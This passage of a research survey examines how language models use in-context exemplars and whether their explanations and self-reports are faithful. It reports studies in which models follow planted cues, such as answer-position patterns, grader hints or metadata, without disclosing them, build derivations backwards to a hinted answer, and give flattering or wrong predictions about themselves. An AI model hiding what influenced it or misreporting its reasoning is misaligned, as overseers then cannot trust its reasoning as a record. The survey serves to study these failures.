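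Tong and colleagues trained small networks to infer the rule from such prompts. With 16 exemplars, the networks' error averaged 1.4% when every exemplar identified the rule and 28.7% when about a quarter did. These networks were built for this one task, so the results support the explanation in principle but don't show that Qwen3 weighs evidence the same way.

### Right answers without the right rule

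Even when exemplars leave only one possible rule, right answers don't prove that a model has found it. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave models 100 or 200 exemplars, each with seven or eight attributes that were low, medium or high. The label depended on at most four of the attributes. The rule required all of the conditions on them to hold ("and"), at least one ("or"), or a minimum number, and the models were told which form applied. An exhaustive search confirmed that 95 of the 96 sets of exemplars fitted only one rule.

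Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters labelled new cases correctly 67 to 83% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to state the rule and applied the stated rules to new cases. The resulting labels were correct only 50 to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models never named exactly the right attributes and usually listed nearly all of them. The models did much better when they received the correct rule, so difficulty with applying a stated rule isn't enough to explain this failure. Ambiguous exemplars can't explain it either.

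A model that knows only part of a rule could still get many answers right. Suppose a rule requires three attributes to all be medium or high, and half of the test cases meet it. A model that checks only one of the three accepts all the positive cases and rejects 9 of every 19 negative ones, so it is right 74% of the time. A model that checks two is right 89% of the time. The four models' accuracy on "and" rules was 72 to 83%.

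To see which components of the rule were missing, the researchers supplied some of them in the prompt. Naming the relevant attributes let the models recover 19 to 84% of the "and" rules but none of the others. Giving only the permitted levels of the attributes helped with at most 9% of the rules. Given both, the models recovered 97 to 100% of the "and" rules and 81 to 100% of the "or" rules, but they only had to repeat what was in the prompt, because the attributes and their levels make up the complete rule for these two forms.

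The researchers then added one wrong level to each condition they supplied. Recovery of "or" rules fell to between 0 and 38%, although the exemplars contradicted the faulty conditions. The models apparently relied more on the supplied conditions than on the exemplars.

Training a model to state rules can make it worse at applying them. After Liu, Wan and Liu trained Qwen2.5-7B only to state rules, it recovered 96% of new rules of the kind used in training, up from none, but its accuracy at labelling cases fell from 64% to 50%. When they trained it both to state rules and to label cases, it recovered 97% of the rules and labelled 98% of cases correctly.

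### From average sensitivity to a single answer

Experiments like these measure average sensitivity, or how much a model's performance over many questions depends on a property of its exemplars. The average can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with correct labels and 80 right with random labels, as many as 40 answers may have changed, 20 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

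A change in average accuracy is also ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B was 47.4% accurate with flipped labels. It may have followed the exemplars on about half of the reviews and its own knowledge on the rest, or it may have given nearly every review the same label. The explanation for its answer on a particular review depends on which of these it did.

Explaining one answer requires changing the exemplars in its prompt and measuring the answer's probability. In the letter puzzle, for example, editing the vvv line shows whether the answer iii depended on it when the other lines stay the same. If the probability doesn't change, the model may have relied on its default rule or on other exemplars.

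## Using exemplars to prompt for explanations

An exemplar can contain an explanation as well as an input and an answer. If every exemplar in a prompt includes an explanation, the model usually continues the pattern and explains its answer to the new question. This method requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities.

The explanation can come before the answer or after it. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the two orders on several tasks. In one of them, the prompt lists facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asks who hangs out with a student. The exemplars end in one of these ways:

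```
Explanation first: Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. The answer is Mary.
Answer first:      Mary, because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle.
```

The order matters because a model writes from left to right. For a prompt P, an explanation E and an answer A, the probability of the response is

explanation first: p(E | P) × p(A | P, E)

answer first: p(A | P) × p(E | P, A)

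If the model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation can affect the answer, although it doesn't have to. If the model answers first, its explanation can't affect the answer, but the explanations in the exemplars still can, because they are part of P.

### An early test on GPT-3 and its relatives

Besides the artificial questions about who knows whom, Ye and Durrett used a version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added, and e-SNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each task had 250 test questions, and the prompts contained 6 to 32 exemplars. The table shows average accuracy for InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, and for the newer text-davinci-002:

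| Task and model | No explanations (%) | Explanation first (%) | Answer first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, InstructGPT | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| HotpotQA, InstructGPT | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| e-SNLI, InstructGPT | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| Artificial, text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| HotpotQA, text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| e-SNLI, text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

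Only text-davinci-002 gained accuracy on all three tasks from explaining before answering. The original GPT-3 and OPT, a model of similar size, gained on HotpotQA but lost accuracy on the other two. On the artificial task, text-davinci-002 also improved by 9 points when it answered before explaining. Its own explanations can't have caused that gain, so the ones in the exemplars must have helped.

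Ye and Durrett then checked whether InstructGPT's explanations were true to the input and whether they supported the answer. Some explanations were not true to the input. In one case, the model wrote that a manga series had 64 chapters, a number that the prompt gave for a different series. Other explanations did not support the answer. For example, the model correctly stated that one man was born in 1835 and another in 1808, but then named the first as the older.

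| InstructGPT | True to the input (%) | Supports the answer (%) | Truth of explanation matches correctness of answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, explanation first | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| Artificial, answer first | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 |

On the artificial task, about a third of the answers did not follow from the explanation the model had just written, so putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee that the answer will depend on it. When the model answered first, its explanation almost always supported the answer, but nearly half of the explanations were untrue. The model often seems to have made up facts to fit the answer.

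Neither check measures faithfulness, since the model may have reached the answer in some other way.

The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the explanation was true and the answer right, or the explanation false and the answer wrong. A false explanation was a good sign that the answer was wrong, especially on the artificial task with the answer first, so even flawed explanations can be useful. On that task, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers and took the first one with a true explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

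Checking facts automatically is harder in ordinary text. For HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett approximated it by word overlap. For each sentence of the explanation, they found the paragraph containing the largest share of its words, and they scored the explanation by the lowest of these shares. For e-SNLI, they measured overlap with the first of the two sentences. A small linear model then combined the score with the language model's probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, it reached 68.5% accuracy on e-SNLI, compared with 65.4% when it used only the probabilities. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, because the false statement about 64 chapters differs from a true one by a single number.

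### Newer models need the exemplars less

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* whether exemplars with worked reasoning still help on maths problems. They first found a fault in common evaluation software, which took the last number in a response as the answer. Their prompts asked models to put the answer in a box, but without exemplars the last number in a response was often not the boxed answer. Exemplars made the answers easier for the software to find, so they appeared to improve reasoning.

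After this correction, recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series generally did at least as well with only an instruction to reason step by step as they did with exemplars. Replacing half of the text in the exemplars with "XXX" made little difference in most settings. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained from exemplars. For strong models, the exemplars mostly set the format, and the ability to write out reasoning comes from training.

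### Exemplars with the answer always in the same place

Exemplars can also influence a model in ways that its explanation leaves out. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team reordered the options in the exemplars so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as A. The answers were still correct, but they now fitted both the rule "work out the answer" and the rule "choose A".

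GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the favoured position on a new question, even when it was wrong. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the chosen option with reasons related to the question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across the ways Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards wrong answers.

The explanations were incomplete because nobody could have predicted from them that the model would often have answered differently with the options in mixed order. Reading them more carefully wouldn't reveal the bias, because each one could look like an ordinary mistake. Detecting the bias requires changing the exemplars and comparing the answers.

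That comparison is necessary because models may be biased toward one answer position even without a pattern in the exemplars. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical model given exemplars without explanations chose A for 76% of the questions, although A was right for only 32.2%. It was biased toward A under every condition tested, but much more strongly with exemplars. An answer of A is therefore weak evidence that a model followed a pattern, unless the model answers the same question differently when the pattern is absent.

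### Whether reasoning models disclose cues

Developers now train many models to write long reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tested whether these reasoning models are more open about what influenced them. Most tests put a cue next to the question instead of in the exemplars. The researchers ask a question with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning discloses the cue:

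disclosure rate = (switched answers whose reasoning discloses the cue) / (all switched answers)

Barez and colleagues list some of the first results, from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different test, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same training in reasoning.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained little of the difference. The kind of cue also mattered, as did the way of judging disclosure:

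| Cue in the prompt | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement (%) | Disclosed, by phrase matching and three other judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You" gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

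The two methods' results differ most for the professor cue. Phrase matching counted any wording such as "the professor believes" as disclosure, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. If a model mentioned the professor but then presented the answer as its own conclusion, phrase matching could count that as disclosure even when Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier 39%, but used more explicit cues and a broader definition of disclosure, and the model may have changed since. Young also included an "always A" cue, but unlike Turpin and colleagues' version, it moved the wrong answer to position A in a single question, with no exemplars to establish a pattern. Only 186 of 5,976 answers switched, and ordinary preference for a position could explain some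 of those.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. Young searched for keywords related to the cues and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The models weren't asked to report what had influenced them, so leaving it out of a short answer isn't necessarily concealment, but it does mean that a final answer can't be used as a record of what influenced it.

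Newer models also follow some cues without saying so. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that each model could usually answer correctly by itself. A simple cue stated a wrong answer in a metadata tag, while a complex cue required a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and the remainder of 2 points to option C.

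All eleven models followed simple cues more often than they chose the same wrong answer without a cue. The share of questions on which a model followed a simple cue without disclosing it exceeded this no-cue rate by between 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3) and 38 (GPT-5.5). With complex cues, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues often but almost always disclosed them.

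The models may write out a calculation because they can't solve it without reasoning text. This can't be the full explanation, because they usually wrote the calculation out even when they could solve it without that text. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training and that further training could remove it.

How often a model follows cues doesn't indicate how often it discloses them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple cues most often but was average at disclosing them, whereas GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and disclosed them least. Both properties can also change during training. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3 after each stage and adjusted the figures for undisclosed cues for chance:

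| OLMo-3 after training on | Followed the cue (%) | Of these, did not disclose it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of reasoning | 19 | 43 |
| Pairs of better and worse responses | 15 | 57 |
| Problems with checkable answers | 10 | 51 |

After the first stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata gave a different one, and openly adopted that answer instead. After the second stage, it followed the metadata less often but was more likely to construct an argument for the answer planted there.

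A cue can suggest an answer without stating it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative views, and asked about matters like a county's vote on resettling refugees. The evidence was a summary or raw material such as emails, and it came in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. They counted a cue as disclosed only if the model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to adapt its answer to the preference.

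Every model disclosed this decision more often for summaries than for raw material, and more often for the user's message than for tool results. The gap between messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The cue's wording was identical in both places, so it can't explain the gap. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in undisclosed influence for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because disclosure got worse for user messages.

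Good results with planted cues may not carry over to a model's ordinary biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that a model can easily recognise and name a statement about a professor because it is in the prompt, whereas a bias learned in training may be harder to put into words. An "always A" pattern is an intermediate case, because it is in the prompt but no sentence states it.

### Incomplete explanations can still affect the answer

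Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling an explanation unfaithful just because it omits a cue. Any short text has to leave out most of a large computation. The cue may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning the model wrote, in which case the text is incomplete but still part of the cause of the answer.

They tested this by combining prompts and explanations that don't normally occur together. Let p be the probability of the answer the cue points to. The "old" explanation is the one the model wrote without the cue, and the "new" one is the one it wrote with the cue but without mentioning it. Then

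direct effect = p(cue, old explanation) − p(no cue, old explanation)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new explanation) − p(no cue, old explanation)

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.10 with no cue and the old explanation. Adding only the cue raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Changing only the explanation to the new one raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30. In this example, more of the cue's influence passes through the explanation than through the direct path, even though the explanation doesn't mention the cue.

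With the cue about a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger when the answer was in the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct options in the exemplars and the suggested answer to the new question. This last cue most resembles Turpin and colleagues' reordering, so their models' explanations may also have carried some of the pattern's influence.

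Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for the same question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. They take this as a sign that a single explanation often leaves the cue out for lack of space. However, a model that mentioned the cue in only one explanation out of ten, independently each time, would still reach 81% with 16 attempts, and a user normally sees only one explanation. For the other two cues, sampling more explanations hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning the cue.

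The indirect effect is better evidence, but it is also limited. An explanation that ends with "so the answer must be B" will make B more probable whether the model reasoned its way to B or started from it. Barez and colleagues describe a prompt with a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". Claude wrote a derivation that included the value 0.8 and ended in 4. Analysis of the model's internal computation showed that Claude had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The intermediate step may well have helped produce the final answer, but the derivation misrepresents where that step came from.

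Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide which explanations mentioned the cue, but the model identified only 31% of those that did, so some explanations classified as omitting the cue actually mentioned it. Two of their other tests gave the same results when they kept only explanations that contained none of the cue's words.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete explanation can contain steps that contributed to the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all explanations are faithful. They disagree about what an omission means, which depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can test whether the written steps influenced the answer by editing them and checking whether the answer changes, as methods that trace influence through reasoning text do. But to understand why the model chose A instead of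 the correct option, the reader needs to know about the pattern in the exemplars. An explanation that omits this pattern doesn't answer that question, even if every sentence in it made A more probable.

### Using exemplars to explain another model

A language model can also explain a different model's predictions. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, gave GPT models examples of another predictor's inputs and outputs and asked which features mattered most. Here the exemplars are the evidence. The following invented lines show the kind of data in the prompt:

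```
Change in input: A: +0.12, B: -0.05    Change in output: 1
Change in input: A: -0.02, B: +0.11    Change in output: 0
Change in input: A: +0.09, B: +0.08    Change in output: 1
```

The output changes whenever A rises, regardless of B, so A seems to matter more. To produce such data for a particular input, the researchers made 10,000 copies of it and added small random numbers to their features. They ran the predictor on the copies and put 16 of those with the most confident predictions in the prompt.

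They tried three kinds of prompt. In the first, they showed the language model these examples, told it to think about the question and asked it to rank the features. In the second, they gave more guidance, telling it to rate each feature from 0 to 100 and then insert it into a running ranking. In the third, as in the prompts with explanations described earlier, they showed it other inputs from the same dataset with the predictor's outputs and feature rankings from an established method such as LIME, and it had to supply the ranking for a new input.

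Five of the eight datasets were tables of data on blood donation, reoffending, income, credit card default and home loans. The other three were reviews from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp. The four predictors were a logistic regression, neural networks with three and six layers, and a small transformer for the reviews.

The researchers could check the rankings for a logistic regression against its known coefficients. For the neural networks, they added noise to the top-ranked features and measured how much the prediction changed, then did the same with the remaining features. If a ranking is good, the prediction changes a lot in the first case and little in the second. For reviews, they removed words instead of adding noise.

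On the tabular datasets, GPT-4's rankings from the first two kinds of prompt were better on average than those from SHAP and input times gradient, and about as good as LIME's when LIME also had only 16 examples. With its usual 1,000 examples, LIME recovered the logistic regression's ranking almost perfectly, as did several gradient methods. Detailed guidance improved GPT-4's agreement with the right ranking by 7%, or by 16% when agreement also required features to be in the right position.

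With the third kind of prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as whichever method had supplied the rankings, even with only four exemplars. But a model could do well by repeating the typical ranking in the exemplars, without working out anything about the new case, because the coefficients of a logistic regression are the same for every input.

On the reviews, GPT-4 picked out important words better than the gradient methods and came close to LIME. But its prompt included the actual words, whereas the features in the tables were named only with letters. It could have picked "terrible" as important to a sentiment classifier without using the classifier's outputs. Replacing the words with arbitrary symbols would show how much it had learned from the examples.

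These rankings describe how the predictor behaves near one input. The first two kinds of prompt assume that the boundary between its two outputs is roughly a straight line there, even if it curves elsewhere. A feature that has no effect on one loan applicant's result could decide another's, so each case needs new examples. The ranking also cannot describe how the predictor works internally, because a logistic regression and a six-layer network that gave the same outputs for the 16 examples would produce identical prompts.

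## Asking the model which rule or prompt part it used

A model can also answer direct questions, such as which rule it took from the exemplars or whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer. Anyone who can run the model can test these replies. If the model in the letter puzzle reports that it adds two letters, it should turn kkkk into six k's. If it writes eight, it was doubling instead. If it reports that the vvv line made no difference, a tester can delete the line and run the puzzle again.

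A self-explanation has to match the model's own behaviour, so a model that wrongly doubles letters and says so has described itself correctly. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared GPT-4's stated rules with both its behaviour and the true rules. They showed GPT-4 descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels that followed a hidden rule. GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label new objects. The researchers turned each stated rule into code and ran it on the same objects. For rules that combined an object's own features, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but only 44.1% of its final rules were equivalent to the true one. When the true rule was "blue or green", for instance, GPT-4's version left out blue circles.

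The 96.3% is weak evidence of how GPT-4 labels objects without being asked for a rule, because it wrote the rule just before the labels and could follow its own text. Its accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was 98.7% when it only had to label them and 93.4% when it also had to state rules, so the request seems to have changed its behaviour. Asking for the rule and the labels in separate prompts avoids this problem.

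### Stating the rule behind a set of exemplars

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, used separate prompts in an early test of whether models can state the rules they follow. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". A program used each rule to label strings of five words or numbers as True or False, and the labeled strings served as exemplars.

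The researchers first checked that a model's labels followed the rule, since otherwise a correct statement of the rule would not describe the model. Ordinary inputs aren't enough for this check, because a model that looks only for lower-case "dog" and one that ignores case give the same labels until an input contains "DOG". The dataset therefore includes 15 kinds of altered input, with changes such as misspelling a word, moving it or replacing "cat" with "gato". Half of the 64 exemplars in a prompt had alterations, but never the kind used in the input that the model had to label.

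Each model was tested on the three rules for which it had labelled ordinary inputs most accurately. It either chose between two possible rules or stated the rule in its own words. A rule other than the one being tested counted as correct if it described the model's labels on a wide range of inputs. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3.

| Model | Ordinary inputs labelled correctly (%) | Altered inputs labelled correctly (%) | Chose the right rule (%) | Stated the right rule (%) |
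|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 shows the clearest gap between following a rule and stating it. The smaller models' failures are harder to interpret because their mistakes on altered inputs suggest they weren't quite following the intended rules.

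The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly on ten rules. When they asked it to state those rules, it failed all 200 times. After training on correct statements of the other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly, and its accuracy exceeded 15% on only one.

The prompt that asked GPT-4 for the rule also contained the exemplars, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them, as an outside reader would, without any access to how it had chosen its labels. The same is true when a model names the exemplar that decided its answer. Sherburn and colleagues therefore consider success on their test necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation. The check on labels is also limited, because a model whose real rule was "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" would pass it unless someone happened to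 try the made-up word.

### Stating a rule and acting on it

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared how well models state a rule with how well they act on it. In their text game, HERO'S JOURNEY, the player has to defeat a guardian. In four of the eight tasks, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon works, and in the other four they determine which extra steps the player must take. The rule is never stated, but the player can infer it from accounts of earlier adventures in the prompt.

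The researchers asked each model to describe the rule, and another model rated the description from 0 to 2. They measured action by multiplying the share of games won by an efficiency score. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, then

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With ten options, success on the first attempt scores 1, success on the second scores 0.44, and success on the tenth scores 0.

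Across six models and eight tasks, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.54. For people it was 0.85, though only seven took part. The models' correlation was 0.72 on the weapon tasks and 0.36 on the tasks with extra steps, where it was not statistically significant.

A correlation like this doesn't show that a model used the rule it stated. Each of the 48 data points is one model's average on one task. If some tasks are easier than others, models will describe the rule better and win more often on the easier ones, even if they don't use the rule they describe.

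Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, also did fairly well even though they described the rule almost entirely wrongly. They may have copied from the prompt. If the earlier adventures mention only three weapons, one of them right, a model that picks one at random succeeds on its first attempt a third of the time.

Zheng and colleagues looked for copying by varying how many of the informative accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B received. On four of the eight tasks, performance mostly rose until the models had enough accounts to determine the rule and then levelled off, as expected if they inferred the rule. On one weapon task, performance peaked earlier and then fell, following the success rate expected from copying.

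A model can also know the answer without acting on it. On the tasks with extra steps, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy when it only had to name the right steps was 0.27 higher than its score in the game. A model can therefore score low in the game despite having a correct rule, or score high without one.

### Naming the part that matters most

Questions about single prompts avoid the problem with averages. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such questions, built from maths, coding, safety and fairness prompts. One of its tasks corresponds directly to leave-one-out attribution. A language model divides a prompt into three components, and a program removes each in turn and measures how often the answer changes. In a separate prompt, the model under test has to predict which removal would change its answer most.

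In one example, two people assemble a 360-piece puzzle, one placing four pieces a minute and the other two. The prompt asked how many hours they would need, and then told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that instruction and answered 1 in all five samples. These were its answers after each removal:

| Component removed | Answers | Changed |
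|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces and speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

Opus 4.7 chose the instruction to give a smaller number, but the correct choice was the request for hours. Its stated reason was that the instruction would push its answer below 1, perhaps to 0.5, although it had not followed the instruction in any of its five answers to the full prompt.

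The example also shows that the deletion standard can reject a sensible self-explanation. Without the number of pieces and the speeds, there is nothing to calculate, yet the model usually guessed 1, so those numbers appeared unnecessary. A self-explanation that named them would count as wrong. The standard can also accept a poor self-explanation, because the main test used only one answer per prompt, so removals often tied and any of the tied components counted as correct. Six leading models averaged 81% on this task, but an unknown share of that score came from questions with more than one accepted answer.

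### A small edit that changed the answer

Another task is to say whether an edit would change the model's answer. In one maths problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer, their combined weight, is 623 pounds. The researchers then added a misleading note: "(In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb.)"

With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten samples, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. Yet when Zeng and colleagues showed the models both versions and asked whether their answers would differ, all three answered no, on the grounds that the note contradicts the problem and they would rely on the calculation.

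In the solutions shown, GPT-5.5 and Gemini both identified the contradiction and gave the note priority. Their predictions described what a careful solver might do, not what they did. Opus 4.7 gave the same reason for its prediction, which counted as correct because most of its answers stayed the same. A correct self-prediction may therefore show only that the model's behavior happened to match its description of a good solver.

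### Results across 18 models

Raw accuracy can be misleading on questions like these. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can get 95% right by always predicting no change. The benchmark therefore reports a skill score:

skill = model's score − score of a simple predictor

For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the simple predictor always gives the most common right answer for that model. When the model has to estimate a number, such as how often its code will contain a loop, the predictor gives the average of the true values.

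The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over nine tasks. Stronger models didn't consistently do better, and some smaller models had more skill than several leading ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

A score of 0.147 is closer to perfect than the scale's maximum of 1 suggests. In the example with 5% changed answers, even a perfect model could only reach 0.05. Two other tasks raise the average because the simple predictor scores zero on both, so any success counts in full. In one, the model predicts its whole response, and in the other it writes an edit that would change its answer.

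### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues also trained three open models to answer questions about themselves. They took prompts from about 100 other datasets, edited them and recorded how each model's answers changed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its prediction of its own behaviour matched the recorded behaviour, with a bonus for a readable format.

The table shows average skill before and after training on all the tasks together. The last two columns leave out the tasks where the simple predictor scores zero and average the published results for the other seven.

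| Model | Nine tasks, before | Nine tasks, after | Seven tasks, before | Seven tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

On those seven tasks, training raised the models to the simple predictor's level but not above it. The comparison is demanding because the simple predictor uses the model's average behaviour in the test, which the model is never given. Results also varied by task. Training only on the three-component task raised GPT-OSS-20B's skill on it from 0.03 to 0.14 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.03 to 0.07, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed just below zero.

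Part of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better self-knowledge. An unreadable answer counts as the worst possible one, and before training, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reached its token limit while still reasoning. Zeng and colleagues divided the gain in raw scores between better formatting and better predictions, and found that formatting accounted for 62% of the gain for GPT-OSS-20B, 55% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Qwen3-8B.

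### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Researchers say a model has "privileged access" when it can use information about its internal computation that an outside observer of its behaviour can't reliably get. Without privileged access, a model could still predict its own behaviour from general knowledge of how language models respond, just as it could predict another model's. Researchers usually test for privileged access by training two models on the same data about one of them. If that model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model predicts it.

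Zeng and colleagues ran this test with models trained to estimate how often an edit would change an answer. Qwen3-8B could predict Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama could itself. That doesn't rule out privileged access, because Qwen was the stronger model to begin with and its general ability might outweigh any advantage Llama had. With Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model predicted itself better:

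| | Skill at predicting Qwen3-8B | Skill at predicting GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

A difference in general ability can't explain this pattern, since neither model was better at predicting both. But Zeng and colleagues don't take it as proof of introspection, and similarity could explain it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models were better at predicting models more similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, so it could have an advantage in predicting itself without observing its own processing.

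Other studies cast doubt on whether the advantage exists. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on claims about its own behaviour and the other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with what they did in nine tests of behaviour, such as giving in to pressure from a user. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour as well as their answers about themselves did. The only reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the predictions more flattering.

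*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers replaced a model's explanation of an answer with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for predicting the first model's behaviour, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. Some of this advantage might come from reasoning text that only the first model had access to, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text.

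These results can be compatible, because the outside models in *Would this change your answer?* had been trained on the first model's behaviour and those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* hadn't. A model may start out better at predicting itself until another model has enough data to catch up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

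### Reports that share a cause with the behaviour

Predictions alone can't show where a self-explanation comes from. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) therefore distinguish accurate reports, which match the model's behaviour, from grounded reports, which also arise from the process they describe. They looked for grounding inside the network.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data included the correct choices but not the weights. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and compared its reply with the weights they inferred from its choices. The model couldn't work out the weights from exemplars in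 the prompt, as it could in ArticulateRules, or guess them from common sense, because they were random.

| Training steps | Correlation of choices with the character's weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it chose. Its reports later became accurate, even though it was never trained to report.

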